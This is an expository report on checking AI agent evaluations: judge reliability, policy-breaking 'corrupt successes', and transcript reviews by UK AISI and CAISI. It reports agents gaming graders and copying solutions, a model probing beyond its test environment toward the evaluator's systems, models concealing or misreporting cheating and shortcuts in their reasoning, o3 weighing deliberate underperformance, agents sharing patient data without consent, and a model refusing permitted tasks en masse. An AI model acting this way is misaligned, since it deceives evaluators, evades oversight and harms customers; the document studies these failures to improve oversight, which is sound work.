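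Results for other judges range from excellent to poor. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, reports 97.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.94 on 100 trajectories. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92, but its researchers counted ambiguous cases as agreement with the judge, which can raise kappa a lot. If the shop's expert had called four of the judge's eight wrong passes ambiguous, and the shop had counted them as agreement, kappa would have risen from 0.27 to 0.39 with no change in the judge.

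In *PAST-Bench* (2026), which tests personal agents, two of the researchers scored 48 samples without seeing the automatic judge's scores. Their scores were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of samples, but the judge's score was that close to their average on only 68.8%. The researchers kept the judge because it can grade at scale, but they do not treat it as a substitute for people.

Two other teams found almost the same level of agreement but made opposite decisions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests agents that explain the inner workings of neural networks. Kappa was only 0.48 for one of the qualities graded, the soundness of the agent's plan for checking its explanation. People also agreed less with each other on this quality, and the researchers dropped it from the official score. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether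 agents help in ways the user did not ask for. Weighted kappa was about 0.50, and the researchers kept the judge. They argue that it is good enough for comparing average pass rates, where errors on individual items matter less.

That argument holds only if the judge is about equally wrong for every agent. A judge that is lenient towards one company's models will rank them too high however many items it grades. ProactBench acknowledges that its sample, with about four items for each combination of model and situation, is too small to measure agreement for individual models. Its raters were crowd workers, not experts, so the moderate kappa may partly reflect the raters' mistakes.

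Adding more judges does not reliably improve automatic grading. Caban cites a preprint by Gurram that measured how well several automatic graders agreed with two people. Substring matching had a kappa of only 0.05. A panel of three models reached 0.43, lower than the 0.57 of a single small model, GPT-4o mini. The two people had a kappa of 0.84 with each other.

In the ClawTrack and Agent-ValueBench studies, the human graders used the same rubric as the judge. This tests whether the judge applies the rubric correctly, but not whether the rubric covers what matters. METR's maintainers followed their own standards, which is probably one reason they disagreed so much more with the automatic grader. If the shop's rubric covers only the amount and the tone, the judge and the staff could agree on every conversation in which the agent promised the money the same day, although the bank needs a week.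 To find such a gap, the shop should ask someone who knows the job for an overall verdict before showing them the rubric.

### A composite score and fifteen deployment leads

Experts can also help to decide which measurements belong in a score. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) compared CLEAR, the five-part score that Naik and colleagues discuss, with expert ratings. Six agents attempted 300 business tasks, and ran 60 of them ten times each to measure reliability. Fifteen people who lead AI deployments at companies each reviewed results on 40 tasks and rated how ready the agent was for use, on a five-point scale. Adding cost to task success raised the correlation with their ratings from 0.41 to 0.58, and using all five parts raised it to 0.83.

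The study measured what the leads thought of the agents and did not follow any agent into production, though Mehta's abstract presents the correlation as evidence that CLEAR predicts "production success". If the leads saw the cost and reliability figures that also go into CLEAR, those shared figures would account for some of the correlation.

The strength of the evidence depends on what Mehta counted as one observation, which the main text does not specify. If each lead was one observation, there were 15, and the 95% confidence intervals run from 0.55 to 0.94 for CLEAR and from −0.13 to 0.76 for task success. If each agent was one observation, there were only six, and the interval for CLEAR runs from 0.06 to 0.98. Treating each of the 600 ratings as an observation would give much narrower intervals, but ratings by the same person are not independent. The reported p-value of 0.03 for task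 success does not resolve the question, because 15 observations should give about 0.13, and 0.03 would fit about 28.

The choice of agents also put task success at a disadvantage as a predictor of the leads' ratings. All six agents succeeded on between 68.7% and 74.1% of the tasks, so the leads had little reason to prefer one to another on that basis. Reliability varied far more, from 52.1% to 72.8% on Mehta's measure of eight successes in a row. Task success would probably have tracked the ratings much better among agents whose success rates ranged from 20% to 90%.

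The study makes it plausible that people who deploy agents care about consistency, compliance and cost when success rates are similar. It can't support CLEAR's default of weighting its five parts equally, or using 0.83 to estimate how well the score would predict failures in use. That would require scoring a larger and more varied group of agents before release and then recording how often each one failed with real customers.

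## Re-scored runs: successes that broke the rules along the way

An end-state check doesn't show whether a refund agent skipped identity verification. Researchers have searched the trajectories of trials that benchmarks had marked as successful to learn how often they contained such violations. Depending on the study, the share of successes with violations ranged from about a quarter to more than four fifths. The studies tested different agents, but they also counted different things as violations, from sharing a patient's details without consent to sending a message at the wrong moment.

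### Four checks on one conversation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this kind of success a *corrupt success*. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, sorts an agent's actions into reading (looking something up), writing (changing a record) and communicating (sending the user a message). It then compares these actions with the tool results, the policy and each other.

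In their example, a customer wants to move a $200 flight from 5 March to 7 March. Rebooking is free within 24 hours and otherwise costs $50. A correct agent looks up the booking, states the fare and the $50 fee, waits for the customer to agree, changes the date and confirms the change. The table lists the four conditions that must hold throughout the run, and a mistake that would break each one.

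| Check | Condition | A mistake that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Every action follows the policy | The agent changes the date before the customer agrees |
| Policy faithfulness | Every statement about the policy is true to it | The agent says that the fee is $80 |
| Execution consistency | The agent's account of its actions matches its tool calls | The agent confirms the change without calling the update tool |
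| Data faithfulness | Every detail that the agent reports matches a tool result | The agent says that the fare was $150 |

An end-state check would notice only the missing update. After any of the other mistakes, the booking still ends up on 7 March.

Each check scores 1 if its condition holds throughout the run and 0 if the agent breaks it even once. Cao and colleagues multiply these scores by the benchmark's own verdict, U:

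U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf.

The first four factors after U are the checks in the table, in the same order. The last two record whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes and whether it answered their direct questions. A single zero cancels the success, so some corrupt successes broke no company rule.

In one of GPT-5's runs, a simulated customer complained about a delayed flight, said she was a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her membership as "regular". When she asked to speak to someone more senior, the agent transferred her to a human colleague with a note that described her as a Gold member. The agent had changed no records, so the run got full marks on the benchmark. But it failed the data faithfulness check, and a colleague who trusted the note might have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled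 to.

### Results for three models

Cao and colleagues had GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 each attempt the retail and airline tasks in τ-bench four times. GPT-5 was also the judge, and it received the policy, the reference information for the task and the whole transcript.

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Success rate after the checks | Share of successes cancelled | pass^4 | pass^4 after the checks |
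|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

The checks also reversed the order of Mistral and Kimi on the retail tasks. Mistral led by seven points under the benchmark's own scoring but trailed by eleven after the checks were applied.

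GPT-5 judged both its own runs and its competitors', and rated its own the cleanest. To test the judge, Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that it had overturned, and agreed with it on 124 of them (95%). The agreement rate was almost the same for each of the three agents, so the judge seldom overturned a success wrongly for any of them.

The readers checked only successes that the judge had flagged, so their reading can't show how many violations it missed. The judge left 88 of GPT-5's successes on the airline tasks unflagged. If it missed violations in 13 of them, GPT-5's share of corrupt successes would be as high as Kimi's, and if it missed them in 61, as high as Mistral's. A little leniency towards its own work could therefore erase GPT-5's lead over Kimi on this measure, but erasing its lead over Mistral would take much more. The readers also knew that the judge had flagged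 every run they read, which may have made them more likely to agree. Having them read a sample of the unflagged successes, without knowing the verdict or the model, would address both problems.

Four Mistral runs were flagged because the agent appeared not to carry out an action, but the cause was the simulated customer's stop marker, which can end a conversation before the agent has a chance to act.

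A larger problem is that the method gives a trivial violation the same weight as a serious one. Kimi scored zero in one run for booking the right flights but telling the customer that one left at 5 pm instead of 11 pm. It also scored zero in another for saying that basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning the exception for cabin upgrades. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest weighting violations by risk. Without that weighting, the figures of 27% to 78% show how often an agent did or said something wrong on the way to a success, but a much smaller share of those mistakes may have mattered to a customer.

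### AgentPex and the rule about messages

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool from Microsoft and the University of Washington. A language model first turns the agent's instructions into a list of rules that a grader can check. In one airline trial, it extracted 68 rules about the agent's output and 36 about the order and combination of its steps. AgentPex also uses the customer's request to predict a plan, the sequence of tool calls a good agent would make. Model judges then compare the agent's trajectory with the rules and the plan.

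Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 recorded trials from τ²-bench, a later edition of τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly in 58 of its trials, and the tool found at least one violation in 48 of those (83%).

Most of these violations were probably minor. The most common, accounting for 449 of the 723 that AgentPex found, was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn, which the instructions forbid. Sharma and colleagues appear to have found it in 128 of Claude's 140 trials. If so, only 12 trials were free of it, and at least 46 of the 48 flagged successes included it. The violation could matter if the message announced a result before the tool had returned one. Otherwise, the customer probably wouldn't notice.

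Most instances of this mistake also came from one model. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake 29 times and o4-mini never did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the 83% is weak evidence about current agents. A check of 15 of AgentPex's verdicts found no false positives, which suggests that it usually applies the rules correctly, but not that the rules are important.

Some of the rarer violations were more serious. In seven cases, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying their identity. Yet it had the best average score on the rules about steps, 80.6 out of 100 against Claude's 59.2, so a shop that chose its model by that score would pick one that had skipped identity checks.

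### Patient consent

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) offers better evidence about newer models and more important rules. Its 47 simulated cases come from the records of patient advocates, who help people get care that a clinician has recommended. In one case, the agent has to find out which insurance plan pays for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier.

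Code checks each action as the agent takes it. The agent must have any permission the action requires and must have confirmed the facts it relies on, and the action must not be on the case's list of prohibited acts. No model judge contributes to the grade, but a language model translates the agent's requests into operations the code can check. Vasudevan and colleagues didn't measure how accurate these translations were in the graded runs.

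Fourteen models attempted each case three times. They achieved all the required outcomes in 921 runs, but broke a rule in 254 of those (28%). Claude Opus 5 achieved the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of those successful runs. GPT-5.6 Terra achieved them in 53.9% of its runs and broke a rule in only 14% of those.

In 164 of the 254 runs, the agent lacked a permission it needed, most often the patient's consent. One patient who wanted a mobility scooter let the agent contact his primary care office. The agent then booked an assessment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and said he had signed a consent form for the assessment, although the form covered only the primary care office.

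The agents don't seem to have broken the rules to save effort. When the same model completed the same case both with and without a violation, the run with the violation took six more steps on average. Ignorance of the rules wasn't the main cause either. Agents opened the guidance on consent in 76% of all runs, and 29% of those runs still had a permission failure, compared with 39% of the runs in which they didn't open it.

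The failures cluster in a few cases. In seven of the hardest, agents achieved the outcomes in 52 runs, a fifth of the 254, and broke a rule every time, usually by missing the same permission. A program had already proved that each case can be solved without breaking any rules. But no human advocate's work has gone through the same checks, and experienced advocates might miss the same permissions.

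### What to check with code and what to leave to a judge

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) divides policies into four classes, three of which code can check. The refund agent could have rules in all four. Checking a $100 limit on each refund requires only the current tool call. Checking that money goes back to the card used for the order also requires the earlier result that identified the card. If an identity check expired after ten minutes, the code would need the time of each step. The fourth class concerns the meaning of a message, which such code can't evaluate.

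For the first three classes, code is the safer choice. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, wrote 125 rules that forbid particular actions in 86 of their 300 tasks. An agent that breaks one scores zero for the task. In more than 2,000 runs by five models, the rules caught 27 safety violations. A model judge missed 12 of them, although it had the full transcript and the code of the grader. Adding the services' own logs didn't help: it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Ye and colleagues present this as a failure of grading that can't see the trajectory, but the judge could see every tool call. It failed to apply a simple rule consistently, and it sometimes made excuses for the agent. (With only 27 violations, the true share that such a judge misses could be anywhere from about 28% to 63%.)

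Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges on a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A script produced correct runs, and a program then planted one fault in each of 300 copies. Four of the six kinds of fault, such as skipping the eligibility check, left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind. It flagged the original correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

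When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was much worse at checking the reply. In 50 runs, the program had added an invented statement to the reply, such as that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge missed 41 of these statements. Mohammadi's eight coded rules missed all 50 because none of them covers the reply's text.

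These results suggest checking the agent's actions with code and its replies with a judge given a separate instruction, although Mohammadi didn't test checking replies separately. Planted faults are also easier to find than natural ones. When a model ran the support desk itself, the judge that checked each step flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that the coded checks had found faulty.

### Agents without a written policy

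The checks so far need a policy, or at least detailed instructions, to compare the run with, but a research agent may have little more than a question to answer. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent's work with its goal and its own plan. GPA stands for goal, plan and action, and the measures are based on how these relate. *Goal fulfilment* is whether the actions achieved the user's goal, *plan quality* is whether the plan suits the goal, and *plan adherence* is whether the agent followed its plan. Two measures involve goal, plan and action together. *Logical consistency* is whether each step follows from what came before, and *execution efficiency* is whether the agent avoided wasted effort. Two further measures cover the choice of tools and how the agent calls them.

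This separates planning faults from execution faults, which need different repairs. The refund agent's plan is bad if it involves paying before reading the returns policy. If the agent plans to read the policy first but doesn't, the fault is in the execution.

Jia and colleagues, most of whom work at the data company Snowflake, give each measure its own model judge. They tested the judges on 59 runs by a research agent in which experts had labelled 281 errors. The judges together found 267 of the errors (95%), whereas a single general judge found at most 154 (55%). Part of that advantage comes from numbers, since several judges have more chances to hit on an error than one has. They also have more chances to raise a false alarm. In an earlier version of the paper, Jia and colleagues report that only 51% of the errors flagged by the plan adherence judge were real, and only 37% of those flagged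 by the plan quality judge. (The second figure is uncertain, because the test runs contained only 15 errors of that kind.)

Low precision is tolerable in a tool that helps an engineer find faults, because the engineer can dismiss false alarms. But it would be unfair to cancel a success on the same evidence, since an agent that abandons its plan halfway may have found a better one.

### Grading the path or the product

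Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls and advises teams to grade what the agent produced, usually not the path it took. In Mohammadi's experiment, the model that ran the support desk completed 60 cases, and 47 passed both the eight coded rules and a check of the outcome. A further rule requiring a fixed order of tool calls rejected 27 of those 47. Some of the 27 may have had a fault that the other checks can't detect, but the judge that examined every step flagged only four of the 47.

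Comparing a run with reference solutions is less rigid, but it can also penalise valid work. *AgentLens* (2026) classes 122 successful runs by coding agents as "lucky passes". In 42 of them, the agent had tried one thing after another until something worked, which is a fair reason for suspicion. But in 15 (12.3%), the agent had produced a valid fix by a legitimate approach missing from the references.

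Anthropic also describes how Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking task in τ²-bench. It failed the task as written. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user, though the airline might like it less. The example is a good argument against rigid graders but a weak one against checking the agent's path. τ²-bench grades the final records and what the agent tells the customer, so the agent failed because the benchmark's designers had a fixed idea of the right result.

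Those who audit procedures reply that some steps are obligations to other people. A patient's consent is part of what makes it acceptable to share their records, but the clinic's booking system ends up in the same state whether or not the patient consented. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), an agent tries to refund $127 for a shop order before the customer has sent the goods back. A monitor blocks the payment because the agent must first verify that the return has arrived.

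Both sides can be right, because a test can forbid an action, or make it depend on an earlier one, without prescribing the agent's other steps. Most of Mohammadi's eight rules work this way, as do the checks by Vasudevan and colleagues and the required tool calls in Anthropic's refund example. The rule that rejected 27 of 47 runs instead prescribed a sequence of steps.

Sharma and colleagues raise the question of which instructions are obligations, using the example of an airline agent that must use a calculator tool but sometimes does the sum without it. If the sum is right, it is unclear whether anything has gone wrong. One way to decide is to consider whether the harm would ever show up in the outcome. An agent that skips the calculator will eventually get a sum wrong, and repeated trials that check the final amount can reveal that. However many trials a team runs, the clinic's records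 won't show a missing consent and the airline's won't show a wrong departure time, so the team has to check the path or the messages for those.

Someone who knows the business should make these decisions before the tests run, because the software's defaults may not reflect them. AgentPex classes its predicted plan, which a language model writes, as "critical", so a low score for departing from it caps the total. It classes rules about the order of steps, such as verifying identity before changing an account, only as "important", so breaking one lowers the average but doesn't cap the total unless another of the tool's judges also penalizes the violation.

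## Transcript reviews: what reading the logs reveals about an evaluation

The logs that show whether an agent broke a rule can also show whether the test was working. An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refused to try, or because the harness left out a tool it needed. It may pass by copying the answer from a website. The score doesn't separate these cases, so several evaluators, including two government institutes, have reviewed their own logs to find out what their scores had measured.

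### 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025), it examined 6,390 logs from its private suite of cybersecurity tasks. Nine models from two unnamed developers had each attempted 71 tasks ten times. In every task, the agent had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, in a simulated computer system. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times as many as models from early 2024.

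Staff began by reading a sample of failed attempts at ten tasks. Some models had refused the task. Others had tried for a while, then stopped and either said the task was impossible or asked the user for help. The staff then used simple programs to count how often each of these behaviours occurred.

The worst case was a model labelled B4. In about 30% of its logs, each around 800 messages long, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually typed the refusal into the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The grader recorded each of these attempts as a failure to solve the task.

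How much the refusals lowered B4's score depends on how they were spread across tasks. If B4 had refused three of the ten attempts at every task, it would still have had seven real chances at each. If it had refused every attempt at the same 21 tasks, the score would not measure its ability on 30% of the suite. The second pattern is probably closer to the truth, since in a sample of attempts at ten tasks that no model had solved, B4 hardly used its two main programming tools on seven of the tasks.

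Other problems arose in how the models interacted with the harness. Models were expected to call a tool in every message, but B1, B2 and B3 did so in fewer than 75% of theirs. When a message had no tool call, the harness prompted the model to continue, which used up part of its token budget. Badly formed tool calls were rare, so the tools themselves were probably not the cause, and UK AISI thinks different instructions might have led the models to call tools more often. The staff had also set every reasoning model to reason at a high level, but one developer's models hardly reasoned at all.

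The models also failed in distinctive ways. A4 switched back and forth between approaches, B1 repeated the same tool calls, and B2 and B3 became wordier and less coherent as an attempt went on. Each failure would need a different fix, but they all lower the score in the same way.

UK AISI also had a language model label the agents' comments in a subset of logs, and accepted the labels without checking them. This probably missed some behaviour, because the labelling model was given only one comment at a time and more than 75% of the messages from model B5 contained no comment. The labelling model found almost no refusals by B5, but a keyword search, which may not have covered the same tasks, found refusals in 10% of B5's logs and warnings about usage policy in 31%.

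### How CAISI searched its old evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past evaluations for agents that had passed in ways the task's designers did not intend. In *Cheating on AI agent evaluations* (2025), Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that invalidates the result. They divide it into *solution contamination*, where the agent gets information that gives away the answer, and *grader gaming*, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

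Such cases are too rare to find by reading a few logs. If one log in 500 contains successful cheating, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 82% of the time. CAISI therefore had model judges read the logs, as it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). For each benchmark, staff wrote a rubric that listed known kinds of cheating, gave examples of what to count and what to ignore, and included an "other" category for anything new. The judges also received the grader's verdict and the intended solution.

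Three judges read each log. For every suspected case of cheating, a judge gave its reasons, the relevant message numbers and a confidence score from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case as detected if the average confidence was at least 5, and people then checked every case in which cheating had led to a pass. The table shows the cases that remained after this check, as CAISI reports them.

| Benchmark | Class | Models, with number of cases where given | Share of all logs |
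|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Solution contamination | GPT-5 (3), o3 (1) | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | o3 (2) | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | o4-mini (5) | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version | Grader gaming | Several, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4o | 4.8% |

If the agents would otherwise have failed, these shares also equal the percentage points that cheating added to the average success rate. They are minimum figures, since people checked the cases the judges flagged but the judges may have missed others. The average can also understate the effect on a single model. All five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which gained one percentage point on the 498 tasks while the other four models gained nothing. On CVE-Bench, which had only 15 tasks, several models found the same loopholes.

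Unsuccessful attempts were far more common. In one comparison, for example, all 14 models tried to guess flags on Cybench, and none ever guessed correctly. These attempts did not affect the scores, but they show what agents will try if a grader is less well protected.

The search also found mistakes by CAISI. Agents could open a configuration file that contained the solution to one Cybench task. CAISI had given agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified while other evaluators had not, and it learned of the difference only by reading logs that those evaluators had published. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI also had not told agents that they could not look up Cybench solutions, or that on CVE-Bench they had to exploit the vulnerability named in the task.

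Some of the agents that CAISI caught had therefore broken no stated rule. Their scores were still wrong as measures of hacking skill, but their behaviour is poor evidence that the models disregard instructions. CAISI has since rewritten the rules, which also reduced the judges' false alarms. It now runs coding tests offline and, on hacking tasks, lets agents use the internet only to install software and visit approved sites.

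A shortcut can come from the harness rather than the agent. Meerkat, another search of agent logs, confirmed 28 instances of cheating across six benchmarks, and the developers' own harness had introduced some of them. An agent that receives a hint in its instructions may do nothing unusual afterwards, so a reviewer needs to see what the harness gave the model as well as the model's actions.

### Is log analysis necessary?

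*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that every serious evaluation should include reading the logs. People who rely on a benchmark score usually infer that the agent has the ability being tested, will be useful in practice and is safe to deploy. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs, compared their findings with other evaluators' reports, and collected cases in which each inference was wrong.

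A score can overstate or understate an agent's ability. Some research agents found the benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers. Other scores were too low. A scoring error led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on a set of software tasks, and installing missing packages raised results on a hacking benchmark by 10%.

Even an accurate score may predict usefulness poorly. In one study of hacking tasks, success kept rising with token use, up to 50 million tokens, so a test with a lower limit underestimates what an unrestricted agent could do. A score can also hide safety problems. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount, and the benchmark counted these runs as failures, just as it would have if the agent had politely reported that the refund system was down.

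Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for reviewing logs. The first is to decide which inference is in doubt, because that determines how much evidence the reviewer needs. A team worried that a coding agent might delete a database needs only a few confirmed incidents, and its search should mainly avoid missing any. To learn how often a fault occurs, a team has to measure both false alarms and missed cases.

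The second principle is to check that the logs contain everything needed to answer the question, and the third is to compare automatic labels with human labels on logs that weren't used to write the rubric. The fourth is to relate the labels to success and failure. If nearly all the cheating occurs in runs that failed anyway, it has hardly raised the score. A *risk ratio* compares the success rates of runs with and without a given feature. If the refund agent succeeds in 40% of conversations in which the order tool timed out and in 80% of the others, the ratio is 0.5. That doesn't prove that time-outs halve the success rate, because complicated requests may fail more often for other reasons and also involve more lookups, and so more time-outs.

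They applied the principles to τ-bench's airline tasks with 13 models. Two model judges looked for failed runs that deserved to pass, and people then checked each task and found faults in 25 of the 50: nine reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight ambiguous instructions, and eight errors in the database, tools or grading. Without those tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

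For the average to rise that much, pass^5 on the 25 faulty tasks must have been only about 1.6%, which supports the finding that something was wrong with them. But the review covered only failed runs, so it would have missed tasks that are too easy, such as those the do-nothing agent passes. The 40.0% figure may therefore be too high.

Two audits of the same 50 tasks show how much reviewers can differ. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25 tasks as faulty, and learned only afterwards that the Amazon team behind SABER had already checked the same tasks and flagged 24. Twenty tasks were on both lists, so the teams agreed on 41 of the 50 (kappa = 0.64). The model judges flagged more of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered sound. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but flagged nine sound ones.

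The logs also showed a difference between models with similar scores. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. Both models are old, but the method would work on new ones.

Better benchmark design can't fully replace reading logs, because designers can't foresee every method that a capable agent will try, and the logs show which ones it used. Many faults are visible in a benchmark's tasks and grading code alone, so not every kind of audit needs logs, but they are necessary for explaining a particular score.

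A harder objection is that model judges must themselves be evaluated, which brings back the problem they are meant to solve. Kirgis and colleagues answer that recognising a specified behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, and usually cheaper than running more trials. Their results only partly support this. The judges missed very little, but a team that trusted them without a human check would have discarded around ten good tasks.

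### A review, step by step

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines the experience of UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other evaluators. A shop that wants to know whether it can trust the tests of its refund agent could apply these steps, along with the lessons CAISI learned, as follows.

Evaluators should record the whole trajectory, including error messages, which are easy to overlook. They should also record the standing instructions and tool descriptions that the model received. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages contained a file path that revealed that the agent was being tested, and evaluators noticed this only later.

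The log should also include the final state of the payment records, why the run stopped, and what the grader checked and decided. It should list the versions of the model, prompt and policy, or the shop won't be able to tell which change caused a problem. Staff should remove customers' personal details before sharing the logs.

**Which logs to read first.** People should read some complete logs, from both passes and failures, before they automate anything. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading runs that ended close to a time or token limit, runs of tasks that the agent passes only sometimes, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. A refund issued after a single tool call, for instance, probably means that the agent skipped the identity check. This selection is good for finding problems but useless for estimating how common they are. For that, the shop needs a separate random sample.

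The first version of each category should be broad, because CAISI found it easier to start with judges that flagged too much and then narrow the rubric. For example, "something is wrong with the agent's account" might be narrowed to "the agent reports an action for which there is no successful tool call". The rubric should give an example that counts, such as a promised confirmation email that the agent never sent, and one that doesn't, such as an offer to send it later. The judge should cite message numbers so that people can check its claims quickly.

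Reviewers usually have to revise their categories once they apply them to real logs. Dubois and colleagues first searched for refusals using keywords such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models also refused in other words. They switched to a model judge with four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. Later they found that some agents had given up by declaring the task unsolvable, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this behaviour.

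To check the judge, people should label a sample of logs without seeing its answers, and more than one person should do so when the category is a matter of opinion. The sample should include passes, failures, every category and cases the judge was unsure about. In the refusal example, the judge chose the right label out of four for 99.0% of 400 samples. However, the researcher who ran the study had supplied the labels, and the definition changed after the results came in. The revised judge was then run on the same validation set, so its performance on new logs remains uncertain.

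To estimate how many cases the judge missed, people also have to read a random sample of the conversations it didn't flag. Suppose the judge reads 2,000 conversations and flags 60, and staff confirm 45 of these. The staff then read a random 200 of the other 1,940 and find two more real cases. At that rate, the judge missed about 19, so it caught 45 of about 64 real cases, or about 70%.

That estimate is very rough because the sample contains only two cases. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 2 to 69, so the judge could be catching anywhere from 39% to 95% of the real cases. Even if the staff had found none in the sample of 200, there could easily be more than 20 among the rest. The shop can narrow the range by reading more of the conversations that a broader search finds, such as all those with more than one refund call, along with a smaller random sample of the others.

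After the review, the shop should first compare how often each problem occurs in passed and failed trials. It can then repair faulty tasks and run them again. Where the agent passed by breaking a rule, CAISI suggests discarding the run if such cases are rare, and adding a check for them to the grader if they are common. The shop has to repeat the review whenever it changes the agent's model. It also has to revalidate the judge if it changes the judge's model, because two models can apply the same rubric differently.

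### When the agent doesn't mention it

Reading thousands of tool calls is slow. Asking the agent whether it followed the rules, or searching its written reasoning for signs that it didn't, is much easier, and UK AISI tried both on its hacking tasks. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. Every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, though no instructions encouraged it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

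The rate did not rise or fall consistently with the models' ability, and UK AISI suspects that training methods matter more. In one incident, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model went outside the test environment and tried to reach UK AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure on a hard task, with no sign of the configuration error or the attempted intrusion.

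Asking the models was unreliable. They did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, as CAISI's experience with incomplete instructions suggests, but even then an evaluator could not rely on their answers.

Their written reasoning was not much better. Models often took a forbidden action without discussing it. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much it reasons at each step, rarely wrote anything about the action. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. UK AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this comparison because it did not have full access to their reasoning. Most companies that build on another developer's model probably lack full access too.

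UK AISI found these cases with a model judge that read actions as well as reasoning, and it considers the rates minimum estimates. To measure how many cases the judge missed, UK AISI tested it on examples that people had already found. Cheating that people overlook is likely to be harder for the judge to detect too, so it may miss more cases than the test indicates. UK AISI also reviews logs by hand for its published capability results. To its knowledge, no undetected cheating has affected those results, but it acknowledges that its methods may work less well on more capable models.

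Training can make written reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

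Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on its reasoning was probably the cause. This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and other models may respond differently. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

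The harness logs every tool call it runs, whether or not the model mentions the call. If the refund agent pays a customer twice, both payments appear in the log with their times and amounts, even if the agent's reasoning mentions only one. A reviewer can also see what the agent looked up before it answered, and whether it ran the check it claims to have run.

Actions don't reveal everything either. Kirgis and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test and then answered honestly. Only its reasoning showed that it had considered this. Evaluators therefore have good reason to keep these records and follow up anything suspicious in them. They still have to check the actions when the reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

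## Independent evaluation: outside re-runs and audits

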